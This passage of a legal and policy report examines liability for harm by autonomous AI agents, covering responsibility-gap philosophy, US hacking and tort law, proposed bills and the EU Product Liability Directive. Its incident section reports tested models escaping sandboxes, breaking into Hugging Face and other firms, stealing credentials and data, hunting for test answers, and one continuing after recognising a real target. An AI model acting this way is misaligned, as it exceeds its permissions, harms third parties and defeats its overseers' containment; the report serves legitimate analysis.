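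Natalie is closest to the reset, but she is not a good example of a moral crumple zone, because she controlled whether it went ahead. Blaming her alone would still be convenient for everyone else who had made the reset possible. Chris would be a better example if he had less power. If he were an employee whose company had given him Ash with its permissions already fixed, he might be blamed, as the named owner, for a reset that he neither saw nor could have prevented.

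Elish's argument also suggests that human approval can be a weak safeguard. If Chris had to review hundreds of commands a day, with a few seconds for each, he would probably approve a bad one eventually. The record would then show that he had approved it, although the company that set his workload had more control over the mistake than he did.

News coverage is limited evidence of how the public assigns blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) cites a study by H. Noh, which found that ordinary people often treat AI systems as moral agents while denying that they are conscious. They also tend to spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved. An AI agent on the internet also blamed Ash, putting it on a list of "arrests" for credential theft and saying that it had accessed and deleted Natalie's password without authorisation. In fact, Natalie had sent the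 password herself and asked for it to be deleted, and the deletion had failed.

### Philosophers who doubt the gap

On the definition in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022), there is a responsibility gap only if nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. Königs describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict what the vehicle would do, but she is clearly to blame because she was careless. She would also be to blame if she knowingly ran a high risk or meant to cause harm.

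Any gap must therefore lie in cases where everyone took reasonable care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say what kind of human behaviour would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is excused by an agent's autonomy. He does not claim that the challenge is impossible to meet, but he lists several philosophers who deny that such gaps arise at all.

Case Study 1 supports his suspicion. It looks like a gap if we consider only the agent's surprising decision, but much less like one once we also consider what Natalie and Chris did. The story would have to be different for there to be a gap. Suppose Chris had limited what strangers could ask for, tested Ash thoroughly and installed a tool for deleting messages. If a customer then innocently asked Ash to remove an old email and it still wiped the account, nobody would seem to be at fault.

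One possible answer to Königs is that autonomy changes how much supervision people owe. Leaving an industrial saw running unattended may be careless, but a well-tested agent is meant mainly to work unattended. If Ash had earned enough trust to be left alone, its autonomy could make Chris's absence blameless. The agents in the experiment had not earned that trust, so this answer does not work for them.

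Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but think society can tolerate them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that a bridge can collapse even though everyone who built it took proper care. People accept this risk if engineers have made it as low as feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way. The carefully managed Ash might pass their test, but the actual Ash would fail because the team could have made the reset much less likely by adding a deletion tool.

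Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Bridge builders have established standards of care, while lawyers and engineers are still arguing about what reasonable care means for AI. This is a good objection to using the argument as an all-purpose excuse today, but it is less persuasive as a reason to think AI could never have such standards.

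Königs also thinks that any remaining gaps are little cause for worry, and he rejects the fear that they would encourage harmful behaviour. He separates blame from moral liability for damages, a duty to compensate someone for harm. If someone can be liable without being blameworthy, the careful Chris might owe money to customers whose messages disappeared, even though blaming him would be unfair.

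Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers nobody. Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "gap". Königs uses the word to mean only that there is nobody to blame. He says that if the definition also required that somebody ought to be held responsible, he would claim that there are no gaps. His view of the careful Chris would be the same under either definition.

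Another paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, explores whether a person could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying so. Chris could announce in advance that he will answer for whatever Ash does. His customers would then know whom to approach, and he might have to pay them if he had promised to. It is harder to see how the announcement could make him guilty of something he had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

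Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes a rule that leaves little room for a gap. He argues that whoever accepts a request is responsible for acting on it, because an autonomous party could have refused. Ash could have refused Natalie's request, and Burgess holds owners ultimately responsible for their agents, so Chris would be responsible. This rule gives owners a strong reason to restrict their agents, but it is too lenient on the person who makes the request. Someone who persuades a receptionist to shred a company's files has done wrong, even though the receptionist could have refused.

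### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove mathematically that some groups of humans and agents cannot divide responsibility properly. They begin with four axioms, or basic requirements:

1. **Attributability:** a party can bear responsibility only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability bound:** a party's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could have predicted that type of outcome, given what it did and knew.
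3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one party must bear more than a trivial share.
4. **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when humans and agents influence one another in a loop. In a hospital, for example, one agent makes a diagnosis, another recommends a treatment, and a doctor reviews the recommendation and sends corrections to the first agent. Each agent gets an autonomy score from 0 to 1. The score is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

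Let *A* be the lowest score of any agent in the loop, and *n* the number of humans and agents in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can make a prediction with a probability above 1 − *A*. The foreseeability bound then limits each member's share to 1 − *A*, so all the shares together cannot exceed *n*(1 − *A*). Attributability rules out giving the remainder to outsiders, because they had no effect on the outcome. If the total is less than 1, completeness is impossible. This happens whenever

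*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the threshold is about 0.667. If *A* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30%, so together they can bear 90%, and nobody can bear the other 10%. In the paper's invented examples, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a financial trading system 0.621, both below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated groups and found that the results matched the formula. They acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

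### What the proof depends on

The contradiction can be derived without non-vacuity, and attributability and completeness are fairly ordinary ideas. It depends mainly on the foreseeability bound, which is much less plausible than it sounds. Suppose a man drops a brick from a bridge onto a road, knowing that it has a one in ten chance of hitting a car, and it hits one. Under the bound, he can bear at most 10% of the responsibility, and nobody can bear the other 90%. Yet he is plainly to blame for all of it, and the example involves no AI and no loop.

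It is a mistake to treat the probability of harm as a limit on blame. Courts use foreseeability to help decide whether a defendant is liable at all, but they do not reduce the defendant's share of liability because the accident was unlikely. Almost every serious accident is unlikely, so such a limit would leave most responsibility for accidents unassigned, even if every machine were completely predictable.

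The claim that autonomy limits prediction to 1 − *A* also has a problem. If an agent had the maximum score of 1, nobody in the loop could give an outcome any probability above zero, even if it happened every week. But a trader who knows nothing about an agent's reasoning can still learn from its record that it loses money on one day in five. Some outcomes may be rare enough to produce the shortfall, but then their rarity causes it, as with the brick.

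The theorem is of little use in Ash's case. Ash and Natalie formed a loop of two, for which the threshold is 0.5. Ash's score is low if Natalie counts as the supervisor, since she approved the reset, and high if the supervisor is Chris, who would have refused. The formula does not determine whose approval counts, which is the central moral question. In any case, Natalie could predict the loss almost with certainty once she had confirmed the reset, so even the foreseeability bound would allow her to bear nearly all the responsibility.

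### Whether liability rules escape the theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that a group above the threshold can avoid the problem by reducing its agents' autonomy, leaving some responsibility unassigned, or giving up the requirements of individual causation and foresight. They argue that better audits help only if they also make the agents less autonomous. This argument concerns only how the shares of responsibility add up, so Chris would still need records to discover that Natalie was involved.

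Strict liability, which EU law applies to defective products, avoids the problem by dropping the foreseeability bound. It can keep attributability, because the claimant must still connect the harm to the company, and completeness, because one company can bear 100% of the loss.

Making a company answer for its staff and agents as a single party removes the need to divide responsibility among them, but the bound would still limit the company's total share. If the company could have predicted the harm with a probability of only 20%, the other 80% would remain unassigned. Corporate liability avoids this in practice because the law does not impose such a limit. Joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a precedent for sharing responsibility, goes further by letting a claimant collect the whole award from one liable party, as PocketOS did from Cursor in the $100,000 example.

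These rules can decide who pays even where Königs is right that nobody deserves blame. If the law made deployers strictly liable, the careful Chris would bear his own loss and owe compensation to customers whose messages had disappeared. If it made developers strictly liable instead, he and his customers could both have a claim against Moonshot or the makers of OpenClaw.

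## AI models that broke into other companies: harm that no person intended

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. Unlike the agent Ash in the Agents of Chaos experiment, which acted on a stranger's request, these models broke in without any person wanting anything from the victims. This matters legally because the main US hacking law depends on what a person intended.

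### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. To see their full ability, it had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, relying instead on a test environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

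OpenAI's later technical report dates the escape to 8 July and the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials. They also took Hugging Face users' private data and copied some of it into public repositories. The agents used four accounts on other online services, with login details that were already exposed on the internet.

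Hugging Face noticed the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. It had first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

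OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents misbehaving in OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own models were probably involved, and told the public the next day.

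Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI blocked the test, shut down the research model and reported the software flaws to the vendor. It also gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. OpenAI did not mention compensation in its July statement.

### Four more organisations

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests.

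In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. A second model published harmful software, which 15 real systems ran, and used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. A third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

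Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it initially reached had not noticed the incidents. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known they had a claim against anyone.

Meta said that Irregular had also misconfigured one of its tests and that a model had then exploited a flaw in a third-party service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). An unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model changed the victim's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta with questions about how the company contains its models and who approves reduced safeguards. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Meta was still investigating.

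### Why the hacking law is a poor fit

The CFAA applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". One of its provisions covers reckless damage, and another covers damage even without proof of carelessness, but both still require the person to have accessed the computer intentionally. A victim who sues under these provisions must prove intentional access, just as a prosecutor must.

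OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack only the computers in the test. Even if they were careless in containing the agents, that does not mean they intended an attack on anyone else. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The CFAA does not require malice, so his remark does not settle the legal question, but it would do little to help a prosecutor.

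If a court treated the agents as OpenAI's tools, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant, OpenAI would be the party using them. The court would still have to decide whether anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

The models' own reasoning also cannot stand in for a person's intent. If an employee had written that a target was real and then continued the attack, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent. Anthropic's model did this, but no person had that thought, and the law does not treat the model as capable of committing a crime.

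A prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. This argument does not fit OpenAI well, because its staff investigated the earlier alerts and fixed the flaw they found.

### Civil claims that do not require intent

Those alerts would be much more useful to Hugging Face as evidence in a negligence claim. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of test but decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of the software that supplied the test environment. OpenAI took that software offline and fixed the known flaw. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents escaped the next day by another route.

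OpenAI can reply that nobody knew about the second flaw, but it accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its decision to restart the tests two days after discovering the takeover is probably the best evidence against the company. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' communications were. That may explain the decision, but a civil court would normally treat what employees learned in the course of their work as the company's knowledge.

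Anthropic's account of its own incidents could also help a claimant. The company describes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers want. That reflects better on the model, but an operational failure is what a negligence claimant needs to prove. Anthropic also names precautions that could have prevented the break-ins, such as checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests as they ran.

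Proving carelessness might not be enough for Hugging Face to recover its costs. Courts in many US states, including California, usually don't award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. Hugging Face paid for staff time and outside investigators, so it might need to persuade a court that the agents had damaged its property by interfering with its servers. OpenAI could try to reduce any award by pointing to the flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

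Hugging Face might also have a claim for breach of contract, because OpenAI was its customer. It usually wouldn't have to prove carelessness for such a claim. But the agents worked largely through other people's accounts, and OpenAI could argue that its own contract did not cover what they did through those accounts.

Product liability fits this case less well, because it normally applies to products that a company supplies to others, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Even under such a law, a claimant might have to show that an internal prototype counted as a product.

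### What AB 316 changes

A California statute, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. Under it, a company sued over harm involving an AI system that it developed, modified or used cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so claimants could probably sue them there.

The statute does not create a new claim. In a negligence case, the claimant must still prove a duty of care, carelessness and a resulting loss. Defendants may still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault.

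The last of these could matter in a case against Anthropic, which could point to Irregular's part in the tests. Foreseeability will probably cause more difficulty. A developer cannot argue as a defence that its agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments may rest on much the same evidence, and judges will have to decide how far a defendant can use the second to reintroduce the first.

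AB 316 does not change the CFAA's intent requirement. The claimant must prove intent, so a company that lacked it needs no special defence. In any case, a state law cannot amend a federal statute.

### Could nobody be liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

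This kind of harm could leave nobody liable. The hacking law does not apply if nobody intended the act, and a negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care. Vicarious liability would not help either, because an AI with no legal duties cannot commit a tort for someone else to be liable for. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies this obstacle in US law, and the UK taskforce found the same one in English law.

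An Australian case is a better example of the gap than the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI had so many warnings. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The case is similar to the Singapore working group's story about Alice, but it reportedly happened. If the man had no reason to expect hacking and the developer had trained and tested the agent carefully, the person who lost the place might have nobody to sue under ordinary fault-based rules.

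Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, is more optimistic about existing law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He suggested that claimants could sue under state tort law and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC could act even if a victim had reasons not to sue, such as Hugging Face's continuing work with OpenAI.

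Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm sues AI companies, also told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of this harm. The legal scholar Anat Lior said courts do not always need to look inside an AI system to find fault, because the circumstances may be enough, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That reasoning would help Hugging Face, since a model in a properly contained test does not ordinarily break into another company.

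Ohm wants the law to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to an AI cyber incident. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably would not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they saw AI as socially useful.

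How many cases fall into Weil's gap depends on how courts define reasonable care. If they decided that releasing an agent capable of hacking was careless unless the developer had taken demanding precautions, few cases would fall into the gap, though some still might. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

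### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA through the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the bill's main terms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

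| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Operators and developers of agents | Developers |
| Standard of fault | Operators: knowing or reckless use. Developers: no reasonable safeguards, if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack | None, so reasonable care is no defence |
| Which harms | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm that agents cause to third parties |
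| Who may act | Federal and state attorneys general, and presumably victims through the CFAA's existing civil claim | Third parties who suffer harm |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | The proposal concerns civil claims |

Hawley has said he is targeting "reckless" design, but "should have known" is a negligence standard. A developer could therefore be criminally liable for something close to carelessness. That would be a major change to a law that now requires intentional access.

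If both proposals had been law in July, OpenAI would have counted as both developer and operator under the Hawley–Murphy bill. It could not have denied knowing that its agents might hack, because it was testing how well they did so. The parties would have disputed whether its safeguards were reasonable, using much the same evidence as in a negligence claim. Hugging Face would mainly have gained a federal claim that did not depend on intentional access.

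Under the CLAIM Act, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its loss, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI's own reports largely establish that its agents caused the loss. Anthropic would be in a similar position to OpenAI even if Irregular had made the crucial mistake, although Anthropic might then seek a contribution from Irregular.

The two proposals differ more sharply on the Australian case. If a similar case arose in the United States and the developer had reasonable safeguards, the Hawley–Murphy bill would give the person who lost the place no claim. Only the CLAIM Act would close the gap that worries Weil, and it would do so by making the developer pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented.

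News reports disagreed about whether the senators had introduced the Hawley–Murphy bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". On 10 October the CLAIM Act was still a draft, and Congress had passed neither it nor the Hawley–Murphy bill. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

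### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration also wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, but thinks existing liability law will do this better than new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has made the same argument.

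A reasonable argument for relying on liability is that the threat of damages lets each company choose its own precautions, and a company usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But Bessent describes something closer to strict liability than to current law. If creators were already liable for whatever they built, Trahan would have little reason to propose her bill.

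Hawley's fellow Republicans on the Senate subcommittee were mostly closer to the president's position. Senator Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive with China, and Senator Joni Ernst said it must continue to innovate. Their concern is a stronger objection to strict liability than to Hawley's bill, under which a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. Strict liability could discourage a careful company from releasing a useful model, but it would also give that company a reason to look for precautions that a court might never think to require.

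A narrower form of strict liability would partly answer this objection. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, proposes it only for the most powerful systems and only when they cause catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when they cannot get the evidence held by the developer. The Hugging Face case partly supports this argument. Hugging Face could investigate its own servers, but the public knows about the alerts in May, June and July because OpenAI chose to describe them. However, the break-in would probably not count as catastrophic, so this proposal would not have helped Hugging Face.

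Open-weight models make both bills harder to apply. After release, their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a court would have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if users can remove it. Under the CLAIM Act, the developer might have to pay for harm caused by an agent that someone else had altered. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in someone else's cloud, and the agent then harms another company.

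More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, 葉 reports. They argue that the models strengthen cyber defence and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect. Neither bill would ban open-weight models, but a liability rule might have the same effect if no open developer could afford the liability. In that case, Hugging Face would lose the kind of model it used to investigate the attack.

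### Finding out about a break-in

Lawsuits can deter a company only if victims know they have grounds to sue. In the break-ins disclosed so far, whether victims found out has depended heavily on luck and on the developers' honesty. Hugging Face detected its attackers, but two of Anthropic's victims did not, and Anthropic notified no one until about three months after the earliest incidents.

On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Executives had also signed safety commitments in September, which Trump called "morally binding". At the Senate hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego objected that the industry has no compulsory system for reporting rogue models.

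Several proposals would require AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The Office of Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about listed incidents, such as a model trying to get around its safeguards. PYMNTS reports that the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. A draft described in Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and submit to outside audits. In September, IAPP thought the chances of passing any AI safety law before the November election might be remote.

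If Moran's bill had applied to the activity OpenAI investigated on 27 June, a report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report might have led the government to ask why the tests were continuing. It would not necessarily have warned Hugging Face, because it would have gone to the Commerce Department, and nobody yet knew whom the agents would attack.

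The seven days would start when a developer knew of an incident or reasonably believed one had happened. Anthropic had the records of its April break-in for about three months before it looked for break-ins, so the duty to report might not have applied during that time. A reporting law would work better if it also required developers to monitor their tests and to notify the organisations their models had entered, in addition to notifying the government.

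Claimants will also need the records to be preserved. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep documents about the Hugging Face incident. These may help the attorneys general decide whether the incident broke consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

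## The EU Product Liability Directive: claims without proof of fault

Members of Congress are still debating whether AI developers should pay for harm even when they took reasonable care. The EU has already decided that they should, though only for some kinds of harm to individuals. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives people a right to compensation for damage from defective products, including software, without proving that anyone was careless. It replaces a directive from 1985, and member states must apply it through national laws from 9 December 2026.

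### Late countries and new products

Many countries were slow to pass laws to implement the directive. Around August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

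A consumer in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, because a directive binds governments. She would have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or try to sue the state for her loss.

The new rules apply to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 rules continued only for products supplied before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product first supplied on the 9th. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

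For a cloud-based agent, the date of first supply may be hard to determine. If a company launched its agent in 2025 and sells a new subscription in 2027, the directive does not make clear whether the subscriber has a 2025 product or a 2027 one. A major change to the software can also bring an older product under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

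### Software, services and information

Software is a product under the directive however the customer gets it, so an agent that runs in a data centre is a product, just like one installed on a phone. The company that develops the software is its manufacturer. The recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, expressly include providers of AI systems.

The Directive does not count information as a product, which could limit claims over an agent's advice. If an agent turns off a home's heating in winter, software has caused any resulting damage. But if it only advises the owner to turn the heating off, its maker may argue that the advice was information, like a passage in an e-book.

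The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as a commercial activity. But a company that builds excluded software into a commercial product is liable if a defect in that software causes damage.

### Damage to people, property and data

Suppose Marta buys an agent to run her home. A local installer bought the agent from an agent maker, gave it control of the heating and sold it to her under the installer's own brand. The agent maker built it on a model from a third company, the model developer. In January, Marta goes away and asks the agent to cut her energy bill. It turns off the heating, the pipes freeze and burst, and water floods her flat. She has to spend €22,000 on floors and walls, €7,000 on furniture and €1,000 on recovering family photos from a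 soaked hard drive.

The directive covers all €30,000 of the damage. It applies to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the destruction of data. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that property damage of any amount now qualifies. Januschewsky explains that the consumer bore the first €500 under the old rules.

Using property or data for work can rule out part of a claim. If Marta is a freelance translator, she can claim for a desk she used for both work and private letters, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. The directive protects data less, and she could not claim for lost files that she used even partly for work. She would also have no claim for the photos if she could restore them from a backup for free, because she would have lost nothing of value.

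### When an agent is defective

Marta must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses, other products likely to be connected to it, its cybersecurity and its ability to learn after sale.

The installer could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the agent carefully or warned that the agent might behave unpredictably. The recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The installer therefore could not rely on the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which caused difficulty in negligence.

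Marta will probably still have to argue about the agent's design, for example that any agent controlling a heating system should have a fixed minimum temperature. She does not have to show that the agent's maker was careless to leave this out, only that the public could expect a safer product. The required level of safety is less certain. A court could compare the agent with a competent caretaker or with other household agents, and the second standard would be easier for the maker to meet if all such agents were unreliable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that proving a defect in complex, adaptive systems will raise difficult questions of interpretation.

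### Three possible manufacturers

Marta may be able to sue all three companies:

| Company | Why it may be liable | A defence it might use |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It made a defective component, and the component made the agent defective | The fault lay in the agent maker's design or instructions |
| Agent maker | It made the agent and answers for the components it built in | The defect probably arose after sale and outside its control |
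| Installer | It presented itself as the manufacturer by selling the agent under its own brand | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time |

The model is a component even if the agent reaches it over the internet. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it.

A maker of ordinary goods can often avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale. This defence is much narrower for software. If the maker of an AI agent can still supply updates, it remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

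All three companies can use the installer's defence in the table, but few companies are likely to succeed with it. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. Some countries may also exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

A company that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer. If a hotel's heating agent injured a guest, the guest could sue the agent's manufacturer under the directive, but would normally need another legal basis to sue the hotel. If the hotel had developed the agent for its own use, however, it would count as a manufacturer under the directive.

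If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the consumer can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A shop that only sold the product becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible EU company, or its own supplier, within a month of the consumer's request. But someone who downloads an agent directly from an American company may have no importer or shop to sue. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that market surveillance rules require foreign providers to name a responsible person in the EU, whom the consumer may be able to sue.

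### Evidence and presumptions

Marta has a plumber's report, the thermostat's temperature record and her message to the agent. These are probably enough to make her claim plausible, which she must do before the court can order disclosure. The court can then require the companies to hand over relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, the installer's settings and the model's test results. It can also require them to compile this evidence in a form she can understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

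The directive's duty to disclose applies to defendants. If Marta sues only the installer, she may need national rules to get records from the model developer. This gives her a reason to sue all three companies, even though any one of them might be able to pay.

A court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
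2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
3. The damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The first presumption may not help against a company that never kept logs, because a company has to disclose only the evidence it has. The recitals partly deal with this by treating a missing logging function as a breach of safety rules, but only where EU or national law requires the function.

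Marta could argue that turning off the heating in freezing weather was an obvious malfunction. The companies would reply that the agent did what she asked. Her case is less clear than the recitals' example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Alternatively, if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she has to show only that one was likely, and the court must then presume it. The same rule applies to the link between the defect and the damage. She does not have to explain how the model works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. If she has already established a defect, and burst pipes are typical of that kind of defect, the court must presume causation whether or not it is difficult to prove.

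The companies may rebut any of these presumptions, but the rules would still greatly help someone like the fridge owner in the English injury lawyers' example, who could not inspect the software. National laws may differ over how difficult proof must be for a presumption to apply. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than the directive's, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

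Marta normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue usually ends ten years after the product was first supplied, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### When does reconfiguring an agent make a new product?

If the installer had sold the agent under the agent maker's brand, the installer's liability would depend on whether it had substantially modified the agent. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

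The directive takes its test for a substantial change from product safety law, which contains several such tests. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares two. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with that law's cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose.

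If no safety rule sets a threshold, the directive's own two conditions apply. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

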